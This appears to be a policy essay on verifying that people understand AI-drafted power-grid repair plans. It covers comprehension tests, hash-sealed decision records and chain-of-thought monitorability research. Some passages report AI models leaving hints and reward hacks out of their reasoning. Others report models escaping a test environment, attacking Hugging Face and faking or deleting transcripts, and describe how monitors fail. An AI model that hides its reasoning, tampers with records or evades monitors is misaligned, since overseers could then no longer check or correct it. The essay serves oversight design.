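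That work had barely begun. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Alpöge released no paper explaining the proof in ordinary language. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the proof passed a separate set of machine checks. Rubinstein also wrote a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. So Rubinstein could be certain of the result while still working out why it was true. A team at Anthropic soon cut the proof to 76,000 lines, with a "readable edition" of 300,000, but people still need to read it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked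 three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this one last.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montréal, says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. A reviewer who approves a plan because the software passed it is also appealing to authority. This point is more useful for reviewers than the one in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, where De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand. That is partly a dispute about the word "proof", and the Riemann hypothesis is true however the dispute is settled.

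Suppose a computer proved that the repair plan keeps every line within its limit whichever other line fails. The reviewer could be sure of that and still not know why one relay setting was lowered, so the plan would be opaque under the promise. The operator could reasonably ask what harm this would do, and the answer depends on what the computer proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that people need to run some tests of their own before they rely on AI-written Lean code. The Riemann hypothesis has a short formal statement, which experts had carefully vetted before anyone proved it. Nobody has a comparable statement of everything a country wants from its grid, so a plan could respect every limit in the proof and still leave one substation easier to black out. Rivals might sensibly require a computer check as well as a reviewer who understands the plan, but the check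 can't replace the reviewer.

### Reviewers who prepare for the test

Participants in the experiments by Oertel and Balepur did not know they would be asked about their code. An inspector cannot surprise reviewers this way, because the agreement would describe the test and every reviewer would have read it.

This may not matter much. If reviewers cannot tell which plans the inspector will draw, their surest way to prepare is to understand every plan, as the promise requires. Oertel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who relied on a tool during a task did worse on a surprise memory test. Tool users who knew about the test in advance did almost as well as without the tool.

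Coaching between the draw and the test is more worrying. A colleague could teach a reviewer the repair plan overnight, even if the reviewer had signed it unread, so the inspector should start the test within an hour of the draw and keep the reviewer away from colleagues. The inspector might also find from the review times in the operator's log that nobody had opened the plan until the inspection began.

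The operator could also train reviewers on the test's format. If every altered copy had two faults, reviewers would learn to stop looking after finding two. Oertel and colleagues planted four faults in some programs and five in others to prevent this. The inspector can vary the number of faults too and write new questions for each visit.

The operator's AI could still produce a crib sheet for every plan, with answers to a hundred likely questions. A reviewer who had only memorised the sheet would struggle with conditions it left out. If reviewers could handle new conditions and explain the steps, they would have understood the plan, even if they had learned it from the sheet. The inspector could also ask reviewers to think aloud, which should make recited answers easier to spot. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, recalls using transcripts of programmers thinking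 aloud in the 1980s to study how they understood programs.

### Understanding that comes from an AI's explanation

The clause allows reviewers to ask an AI to explain a plan, and most probably will. But the explanation may not match the plan. The grandmasters also learned from a machine, but they studied its actual calculations instead of an explanation in words.

A reviewer might understand the AI's account of the repair plan while the control room carried out something else. A similar mismatch has occurred in mathematics, where OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, with a written argument for people and a Lean version for computers. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two do not correspond, so someone who understood the written argument would have understood a different proof from the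 one the computer checked.

The inspector can guard against this by scoring reviewers' predictions against a simulation of the plan rather than against the AI's explanation. The altered copies can help too. If the inspector changes a relay setting but leaves the AI's original explanation attached, a reviewer who relies on the explanation will probably miss the fault.

Research is mixed on whether AI explanations help people understand. Shen and Tamkin grouped the AI users in their study by how they had used the assistant, and the groups' average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 86%. People who asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions were in the better-scoring groups. But the 86% came from two people, who had the AI write the code and then questioned it about the result. In the website study, the six people who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension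 questions, about the same as the 25 who only pasted in the task's instructions. So an inspector who sees a record of a long conversation between a reviewer and an AI about a plan can't assume that the reviewer understood it.

### An inspector who knows less than the reviewers

The inspector may know much less about protecting a grid than the people taking the test, but most of the marking needs no expertise. The simulator gives the answer to each prediction, and whoever planted a fault knows where it is. Oertel and colleagues chose fault-finding partly because it is easier to judge than written answers.

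Writing good questions takes more knowledge, but an inspector could hire a neutral grid engineer to prepare templates once, then have a trusted model fill them in for each plan. Balepur and colleagues similarly had an AI model write questions about how each student's code worked, using 12 templates that a professional engineer had reviewed. Trying the questions on people who have never seen the plan would show whether the wording gives away the answers. When Balepur and colleagues did this, two students who had not seen the code got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

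Explanations are the hardest part to mark. A fluent engineer could give a bad reason for lowering a relay setting, and an inspector who wasn't an engineer might believe it. Qiao and colleagues had two people score written answers independently, and their scores agreed closely, but both scorers had co-written the study and knew the code. An inspector without such knowledge can often turn the explanation into a prediction. If the reviewer says that the old setting would have cleared a fault too slowly, the inspector can restore that setting in the simulator and see whether it does.

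This works only if the simulator gives accurate results, and the operator owns the simulator. The inspector should check it against an independent program on a sample of cases, but this requires a working model of the grid. Such a model, along with a list of the faults that the operator's engineers tend to miss, would be very useful to a state planning an attack, so the operator has a legitimate reason to refuse. The rivals could ask a third party to run the test on the operator's premises, keep the questions there, and report only the scores of the reviewers and the summary readers.

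## Checking records of decisions against what was done

A comprehension test cannot show whether the control room carried out the plan the reviewer approved. To check this, an inspector needs a record of the approved plan, a record of what happened, and some assurance that nobody rewrote either one before the inspection.

### One plan from draft to inspection

For the repair of the high-voltage line, the record might develop like this:

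1. On Monday an AI system drafts the plan. The operator saves it as a file, calculates a short fingerprint of the file, and sends the fingerprint, but not the plan, to a third party. The third party notes when it arrives.
2. On Wednesday the reviewer approves the plan, writes down why it needs each major step, and signs with a personal key. The signed approval includes the plan's fingerprint, and the operator lodges a fingerprint of the approval too.
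3. On Thursday the control room carries out the plan. A log stores every command with its time, its value and the plan's fingerprint. That evening the operator lodges a fingerprint of the log.
4. In September an inspector picks this record, and the operator hands over all three files. The inspector recalculates the fingerprints, checks them against the third party's copies, and compares the plan with the log step by step.

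The plan and the approval form a sealed record, a decision record whose cryptographic fingerprint is taken before the action so that later changes can be detected. A hash function produces the fingerprint by turning a file of any length into a short string of characters. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) gives the example of the Book of Genesis, which a common hash function turns from 39,808 words into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can work out the text from the string or find a second text with the same string. If the operator altered a relay setting in the file in July, a fingerprint computed in September would not match the one from that Monday.

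Two programs may save the same plan with different spacing or date formats, which would change its fingerprint and cause a false alarm. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, therefore recommends converting every record to one agreed format before fingerprinting it. Rival states may also distrust each other's hash functions. For arms control, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes using both sides' functions in parallel, so that the seal holds as long as either one is secure.

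A short plan may also be easy to guess. If the rival knew everything in the repair plan except the six relay settings, it could fingerprint all one million combinations and see which one matched. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before calculating the fingerprint and revealing the number only to the inspector.

A matching fingerprint proves that the file existed by the time the third party received its fingerprint, and that nobody has changed the file since. As Brömme stresses, it does not prove that the contents are true or that the system captured what happened. For example, the fingerprint of a signed plan will match even if the reviewer signed the plan without reading it.

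The planning AI, like the operator's managers, might tamper with the records. In the 2026 incident that Brömme was responding to, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Independent investigators found that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack, and documented attempts to fake, edit or delete the transcripts. The grid operator should therefore run the sealing software on a machine that the planning AI cannot reach.

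### The precedent from autonomous weapons

The closest precedent is a proposal for verifying a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, started from a problem much like the grid inspector's. A drone that waits for a human command and one that picks its own targets may differ only in their software. They wrote that verifying that the software has no autonomous option is "virtually impossible", and that armed forces would find the attempt far too intrusive. They proposed instead to check after an attack whether a person had ordered it.

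Under one proposed scheme, the control console would record the video and data that the operator saw, the commands it received, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. A camera would film the operator's hands on the controls. The state would keep all these records. A device called a "glass box", with publicly known hardware and software, would store only a hash of the record and the time of the attack command. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would visit regularly to collect the hashes, which would reveal nothing about tactics. If inspectors learned of a suspicious attack, they could ask for the record behind it and use the hash to check that it was the original.

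A second glass box, on the weapon, would record when the weapon fired. The console would send its hash and time stamp to this box straight after the attack. If the weapon fired before the console issued the command, the command cannot have caused the shot. If the console's hash is missing from the weapon's box, there is no proof that the console and the weapon were in contact.

The grid operator could copy this arrangement. A glass box at each substation could record the time of every change to a relay setting and the plan fingerprint that came with the command. A change without a fingerprint would be visible in this record even if the control room's own log showed no problems.

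However, the scheme was designed to show that a person gave the command, which is less than the promise about comprehensible plans requires. Gubrud and Altmann do say that the commander must have enough information to judge the target "without relying on machine assessment", and must otherwise hold fire. But a recording of the screen shows what information the commander had, not whether they understood it. Responsible Statecraft argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target is ratifying a recommendation "whose premises they cannot inspect". ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, to discourage rubber-stamping. Sealed records could easily show whether the five seconds had passed, but that is very little time to understand a plan.

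Later work has mostly added other sources of evidence. In a follow-up, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argued that sealed records, routine inspections and national intelligence should together be enough to deter cheating. Mittelsteadt was more hopeful about reading software, suggesting that an inspector could examine just the code that controls the weapon's firing, trace where its commands come from, and keep a hash of it to reveal later changes. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) looked for evidence outside the control of the weapon's owner, such as reactions too fast for a person or a crashed drone that had no way to receive commands.

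*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) keeps the 2013 scheme and adds detail to its procedure. The treaty organisation would choose attacks at random, or because something looked suspicious, and would ask for the data some months later, when it no longer mattered to the fighting. Waiting would help the grid operator much less, because a power line may stay in place for decades. Inspectors should therefore read the operator's plans on its premises and leave them there.

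Altmann also wrote that ways of cheating still needed systematic study. One foreseeable way is for the operator to have a reviewer sign fifty versions of the repair plan, seal them all, carry out whichever version the AI chose on the day, and show the inspector only that one. The third party could expose this by numbering every fingerprint and making the operator account for all of them.

There is still no treaty that would use the scheme. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States and Russia kept a UN conference in November from agreeing to negotiate one. Earlier that year, Reaching Critical Will reported complaints that agreed language on traceability was no longer in the draft under discussion.

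### What a log can reveal about a sham review

In March 2023 ProPublica reported on how doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, reviewed claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system compared each test or treatment with the diagnoses the company accepted for it and sent claims that didn't match to a doctor. Former employees said the doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening patients' files. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

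One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February of that year. Even if the doctor had done nothing else for eight hours a day over forty days, that would leave less than ten seconds per claim. An inspector can calculate this from the number of rejections and the dates, even if the company disputes how its software measured the time.

Cigna disputes this, and said in July that press reports had misrepresented a process for speeding up payments (Cigna, 2023). In a longer statement, Cigna wrote that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that medical directors review those where the codes don't match. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* adds that, according to Cigna, a physician reviews each of these claims individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. A former Cigna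 doctor had told ProPublica that a batch of 50 took ten seconds. The two accounts agree that doctors received claims in batches but differ on how the doctors handled them.

The dispute has been in court since 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said it would not support the patients' case anyway. Cigna said the doctors saw the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could rely on policies that already reflected the medical research. By this argument, the review can be quick because the company did most of the thinking when it wrote the policy. A grid operator could similarly argue that its engineers had studied the AI's general method, so each plan needed only a glance. The draft clause rules this out by requiring the reviewer to say what each step of the specific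 plan will do.

Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that a judge had let part of the suit continue but dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. By August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties were still questioning witnesses. The court's schedule put the trial in November 2027, more than four years after the article. Rivals could not wait that long to settle what counts as a review, so they should write down the minimum time and work a review requires before anyone alleges a breach.

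Measuring people's work through logs can also put pressure on them. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Debby Day, a former medical director, said her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, she alleged that speed affected raises and bonuses, while Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. An inspector should ask for the operator's performance targets along with its logs, because a bonus for approving four plans a day would give reviewers a reason to ignore the two-day rule.

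If inspectors check only the hours spent on review, reviewers may leave a plan open on the screen while they do something else. A record of the work itself, such as the simulator's log, is harder to fake. A reviewer has to know what would happen if any neighbouring line failed, so the log should contain at least one run for each of those lines. If it contains no such runs, the inspector should choose that reviewer for a comprehension test.

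### Reasons written after the decision

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the patients in ProPublica's report. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, saying it was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The second doctor's stated reason is poor evidence of why the first doctor refused, or of whether the first doctor thought about the claim at all, even if the second doctor sincerely believed it.

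The grid inspector would have the same problem if the operator explained its decisions only when asked. Suppose the inspector asks in September why the plan lowered the relay setting at the second substation. A good engineer could study the plan, run the simulator and write a convincing answer in an afternoon, and an AI system could write one in a minute. The answer might show that somebody understood the plan in September, but not that the reviewer understood it before the control room acted. The operator therefore has to seal the reviewer's reasons before sending the first command. The reviewer can add notes later, as long as each note has its own date and the original stays unchanged.

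Sealing fixes the date of the reasons but does not show who thought of them. The inspector can search for approvals that repeat the same paragraph or copy the AI's explanation. The draft clause helps with this search because it requires the operator to keep every question that reviewers ask the AI and every answer it gives. Copying would be another good reason to test the reviewer, but it would not prove that the reviewer failed to understand the plan, since the AI's wording may have been clear and correct. (Whether an AI system's explanation reflects how it reached the plan is a separate problem.)

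Asking reviewers for predictions may be more useful than asking for longer reasons. Before the repair, the reviewer could write that the busiest neighbouring line will carry 92% of its limit after the fourth step, and Thursday's meter readings will show whether that was right. A reviewer who approves 50 plans a year and makes five predictions about each would produce 250 predictions, which an inspector could score without understanding much about grids. A bad score would be hard to explain away, but a good score would be weaker evidence than a good result in a supervised test, because the reviewer could copy the numbers from the simulator.

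### When the action differs from the plan

Even an honest operator will rarely follow a plan exactly. Suppose the log of the repair differs from the plan in three places. Work began 40 minutes late because the crew was stuck in traffic, the gas plant produced 203 megawatts instead of 200, and the relay at the fourth substation was set to 6 instead of 5. The delay is probably harmless, unless demand rose in the meantime. The extra output is too small to matter. The relay setting might be a typing mistake, or might come from another plan that no reviewer saw.

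Under the draft clause, a changed plan is a new plan that needs its own approval. Read literally, the clause would make the traffic jam a breach. If one record in five contained a trivial difference, an inspector who checked 60 records would find about twelve, and the operator could dismiss a serious discrepancy as just another trivial one.

The plan should therefore include the tolerances. The repair plan could allow a start between 09:00 and 11:00 and an output between 195 and 205 megawatts, but require the exact relay settings. The reviewer would approve the whole of both ranges, and any action within them would match the plan. If something fell outside the ranges, the control room would have to stop and get new approval. Stopping halfway through a switching sequence can be dangerous, so the plan should also name safe points the control room can return to.

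An operator could cheat by making the plan's tolerances very wide. If the plan allowed any relay setting from 1 to 10, the log would match the plan whatever the AI did. The comprehension test guards against this because the inspector can ask about any combination within the approved range. A reviewer who can explain a setting of 5 but can't say what would happen at 9 does not understand the plan as written.

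### Sixty records out of a thousand

If comparing a plan with its approval and its log takes an engineer a day, one engineer would need more than four years to check all 1,000 of the operator's records, or about three months to check 60.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 records are bad, meaning that a proper check would reveal a breach. The first record that the inspector draws has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being good. If it is good, the second has a 949 in 999 chance, and so on. Multiplying the 60 fractions gives a chance of about 4% that every record in the sample is good, so the inspector has about a 96% chance of meeting at least one bad one. The chance falls quickly when there are fewer bad records to meet:

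| Bad records among 1,000 | Chance of meeting at least one in 60 checks | Chance of meeting at least one in 260 checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 96% | Almost certain |
| 10 | 46% | 95% |
| 1 | 6% | 26% |

A clean sample of 60 is therefore good evidence against routine cheating but weak evidence against cheating on a few important occasions. These figures assume that the inspector recognises every bad record in the sample. If the inspector recognises only half of them, the chance of catching an operator with 50 bad records drops from 96% to just under 80%.

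The inspector has to draw the sample at random after the operator has sealed the records, or the operator could alter the ones it expected to hand over. The inspector can still check some kinds of plan more heavily than others, since an operator is most likely to break the promise where it would gain most from an opaque plan. Suppose that 100 of the plans change relay settings and that all ten bad records are among them. If the inspector uses 40 of the 60 checks on those plans, the chance of finding a bad record rises from 46% to more than 99%. The other 20 checks should go to the remaining plans, because the operator may guess which plans the inspector considers most important.

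No sample of the records, however large, will include an action that the operator never recorded. Numbering the records would reveal that one had been deleted, but not that one had never been created. Brömme notes that a check for completeness needs an independent source for the list of events that should be there. The inspector can therefore start with events that happened on the grid and ask for the plan behind each. If the operator carried out 1,000 recorded plans and 50 opaque plans without records, an inspector who drew 60 at random from a complete list of all 1,050 would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that had no record.

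Such a list is hard to get. An inspector can read a relay's present setting at the substation, and neighbouring countries can measure the power that flows across shared lines. But if the control room changed a setting at 02:00 and restored it at 04:00, an inspector who arrives later may find no trace of it unless a glass box stored both changes. The operator can also admit to the change but say that an engineer worked it out without AI, in which case the clause does not apply. The inspector cannot check this from meter readings, which would be the same whether a person or a machine had chosen the setting.

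## Using a system's written reasoning as evidence

The sealed record of the line repair contains the plan, the reviewer's approval and the control room's log. The operator could add a fourth file, the chain of thought that the planning model wrote on Monday. Sealing it with the plan would stop anyone from substituting a tidier version in September.

The plan contains only the model's final choices, while the chain of thought may also show the options it rejected and the assumptions it made. Suppose the model wrote two things that don't appear in the plan. The first was that Sunday would have been safer because demand is lower, but the crew roster listed nobody for that day. The second was that it was assuming the gas plant would be available, because its copy of the maintenance calendar ended in May. A reviewer who reads the chain of thought can phone the gas plant to check, and an inspector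 can later ask whether anyone made that call.

The file might also reveal a harmful reason for the model's choice of relay settings, which would be strong evidence of a serious problem. An innocent-looking file would be much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong, because the model may have left out what drove its decision or done the decisive reasoning without writing it down.

### Missing reasons and unwritten work

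Researchers test for missing reasons by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer but never mentions the hint, its chain of thought has left out the cause of the switch. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that earlier experiments found models doing this. The grid operator could have the same problem if the vendor gave the model standing instructions to favour one company's power stations, because the model might obey while writing only about voltages.

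Training can make such omissions more common. Google DeepMind analysed a small training run, separate from its products, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its chain of thought. The model sometimes earned high scores by cheating instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The share of these hacks it failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from the company's safety document for its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

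Developers have applied this kind of pressure by accident. In some of the training for recent OpenAI models, the automated graders that set the rewards could see the chain of thought. OpenAI published an analysis of whether this had damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with it. The review adds that Anthropic has made the same mistake.

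A model's written reasoning may also omit the work that produced its answer. The model may settle on an answer internally and then write plausible reasons for it, or it may need the extra computation it does while writing, even though the words do not describe it. To detect this, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends altering the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. If an inspector deleted the passage comparing two sets of relay settings and the model still chose the same set every time, the passage might have had little to do with the choice.

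*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and found that monitoring can fail even when a model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer. This is evidence against the argument, made by some researchers, that such a need makes the chain of thought trustworthy. An inspector who shows that a model had to write something down therefore can't assume that it wrote down the reason for its choice.

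### Putting a number on monitorability

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to measure how well a monitor, in their case another AI model, can use a chain of thought to predict some property of the behaviour of the model that wrote it. They did not try to establish whether the chain of thought is a true record of that model's computation. By this measure, a model that reasons faithfully in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that doesn't understand French.

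Their score is a product of two rates:

> monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

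Suppose that in 10 of the grid operator's 1,000 plans, the model's choice depended on something the plan does not mention. A monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99% of the plans correctly but would score 0, because it would catch none of the ten. A monitor that caught eight of the ten and raised false alarms on 5% of the other plans would score 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If 200 plans had such an omission instead of 10, a monitor with the same two rates would still score 0.76, so we can use the score to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

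An inspector would also need to know how common bad plans are. If ten of 1,000 plans were bad, this monitor would flag about 58 plans, only 8 of them bad. A flagged plan would therefore have about a 14% chance of being bad, which is enough to justify testing the reviewer's comprehension but not to justify an accusation. Two of the roughly 942 unflagged plans would be bad. Reading the reasoning would thus reduce the chance that an unflagged plan was bad from 1% to about 0.2%, provided that the monitor did as well on real plans as in tests.

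Testers have to know the right answers to calculate the score. Guan and colleagues sometimes changed the model's input and checked whether the monitor could tell that the change had influenced the model. They also used mathematics problems that can be solved in only a few ways, and checked whether the monitor could find one of those methods in the reasoning. Other tests gave the model an impossible programming task, so it could pass the automatic checks only by cheating.

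In one study, most of the leading models tested were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the actions and final answers, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, did not materially reduce monitorability. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them improved monitorability further.

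A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's performance and be easier to monitor, although it uses more computing power. A grid operator that plans repairs days ahead could probably accept the extra computation, and the two states could write a minimum reasoning setting into their agreement.

An inspector could repeat much of the measurement, because in April 2026 the team released most of its test data and the code that computes the score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). But the inspector would need the raw chain of thought, so a vendor that gives its customers only summaries would have to make an exception.

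### Scores that may fall as models improve

Less than a year later, OpenAI was more pessimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought looks like. Both abilities could make a model harder to monitor.

The first ability improved as perplexity after pretraining fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and pretraining is the initial stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of writing. Some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second ability. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they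 become more intelligent.

The finding about control differs from OpenAI's March 2026 report that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought and that further training after pretraining quickly made them worse at it. The two may be compatible, since the November finding is only that reinforcement learning can increase control. Still, a rival would be unwise to rely for several years on a measurement that changed direction within eight months.

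The finding about pretraining is harder to address in an agreement. Developers try to lower perplexity whenever they pretrain a better model, so a ban on unusual architectures would not stop unwritten reasoning from growing. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence of the relationship between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. Rivals could then use a model's perplexity to estimate how much it can do without writing anything down, and investigate any model far above the trend.

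### Opaque serial depth

A monitorability score requires a finished model, so it suits a performance gate. A design rule needs a measure that people can calculate from the model's architecture, such as opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) at Google DeepMind formally defined in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

They imagine the model as a circuit of very simple operations, each of which combines at most two numbers, and count the operations along the longest path that does not pass through readable text. They don't count layers because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂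 *n* steps, rounded up.

Their smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output:

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a number and applies a simple function to the result, which takes two steps.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers at once, adds the results in two steps and applies the function, which takes four steps.
3. The output multiplies four numbers and adds the results, which takes three steps.

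The depth is therefore nine. By the same method, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models has a depth of at most 4,490, and the largest has a depth of at most 11,662. These are upper limits because a shallower circuit might do the same job.

Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for a standard Transformer:

> depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. For a model with 60 layers and 8,192 numbers per token, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps.

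| Model | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model with 60 layers | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| The same 60 layers, each used twice | 2 × 60 × 86 | 10,320 |
| Ordinary model with 120 layers | 120 × 86 | 10,320 |
| The 60-layer model, carrying its internal numbers through 1,000 rounds of latent reasoning | 1,000 × 60 × 86 | 5,160,000 |

Reusing a model's layers once doubles its depth, but makes it no deeper than an ordinary model with twice as many layers. Both can do equally long hidden calculations, yet an agreement that banned all reuse would forbid the model that reuses layers and allow the ordinary one. A limit on depth would treat them alike and still exclude the last model by a wide margin. Redwood Research found no open-weight chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and adds that even doubling the depth would equal years of ordinary growth.

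Two engineers who both know a model's architecture will agree on its depth only if they first agree on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text and refines it over as many as 48 steps. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts count as readable, and roughly 48 times in the worst case if they do not.

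Under Redwood Research's rule, text counts as readable if the model learned its words from material that people can understand, and nobody has since added new symbols or trained the model to use the words as a code for another kind of data. The text can degenerate into gibberish during training and still count. Redwood Research accepts this so that people can settle the depth figure before training begins. A low depth therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow what the model writes, so the grid agreement would need a separate test of legibility.

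### The Astra case

The dispute over OpenAI's Astra model shows how little of this an outsider can currently check. It began on 1 September 2026 with a report in The Information. Hashim says the claim about recurrent depth, the reuse of layers, came from one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that the report, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

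OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expected chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and promised more details of the architecture later. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. That sounds like an admission that Astra uses it, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* says OpenAI has never categorically confirmed this.

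OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety document that accompanies the model, is dated 3 September. It reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and states that Astra can do many more tasks without any chain of thought. This is consistent with Pachocki's figure, because a model can be modestly deeper than GPT-4 and also much harder to monitor, especially if better pretraining is part of the cause.

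Critics raised several objections. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face in July. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

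Redwood Research questioned the comparison with GPT-4 because OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. Astra could therefore be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. For example, if GPT-4 had a depth of 10,000, the model before Astra 7,000 and Astra 19,000 (all invented figures), Pachocki's statement would be true, but Astra would be 2.7 times as deep as the model it replaced.

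Outsiders therefore know about the technique mainly from a leak, and about the depth limit and the fall in monitorability mainly from the company. AISI's own pre-release tests point to the same general decline in monitorability, but no outside evaluator appears to have published a measurement of Astra's depth or shown how much of the decline the architecture caused.

Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly, while Pachocki had pointed to other causes. OpenAI's November study found that both pretraining and architecture can increase unwritten reasoning, so it does not settle the matter. Outside researchers can't test this by varying Astra's loops. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) instead used Ouro, the only open model family its authors knew of that let them vary the loops.

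OpenAI did not breach any agreement. The red line that one former employee accused it of crossing was an informal norm, and the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues made non-binding recommendations. OpenAI also published the unfavourable result itself.

If the grid operator's agreement had limited depth to twice that of GPT-4, however, the rival state could not have checked whether Astra complied. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture, so both depths were secret. If the agreement had used an open-weight model for comparison, the rival could at least have calculated that model's depth itself.

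### What developers could disclose

Nine days after The Information's report, Redwood Research published its proposal for regular disclosure by OpenAI and its competitors. The proposal asks companies to report a figure for depth, which evaluators might verify by interviewing staff, and to say whether their AI agents communicate in text or by passing each other internal numbers. It also asks them to publish what they know about how architecture and training affect monitorability.

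Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, perhaps every six months. Some experiments would be stress tests, in which testers try as hard as they can to get a model to do a forbidden task without its monitor noticing. Stress tests matter to an inspector because a model that looks monitorable in ordinary use may look much less so when someone tries to make it fail.

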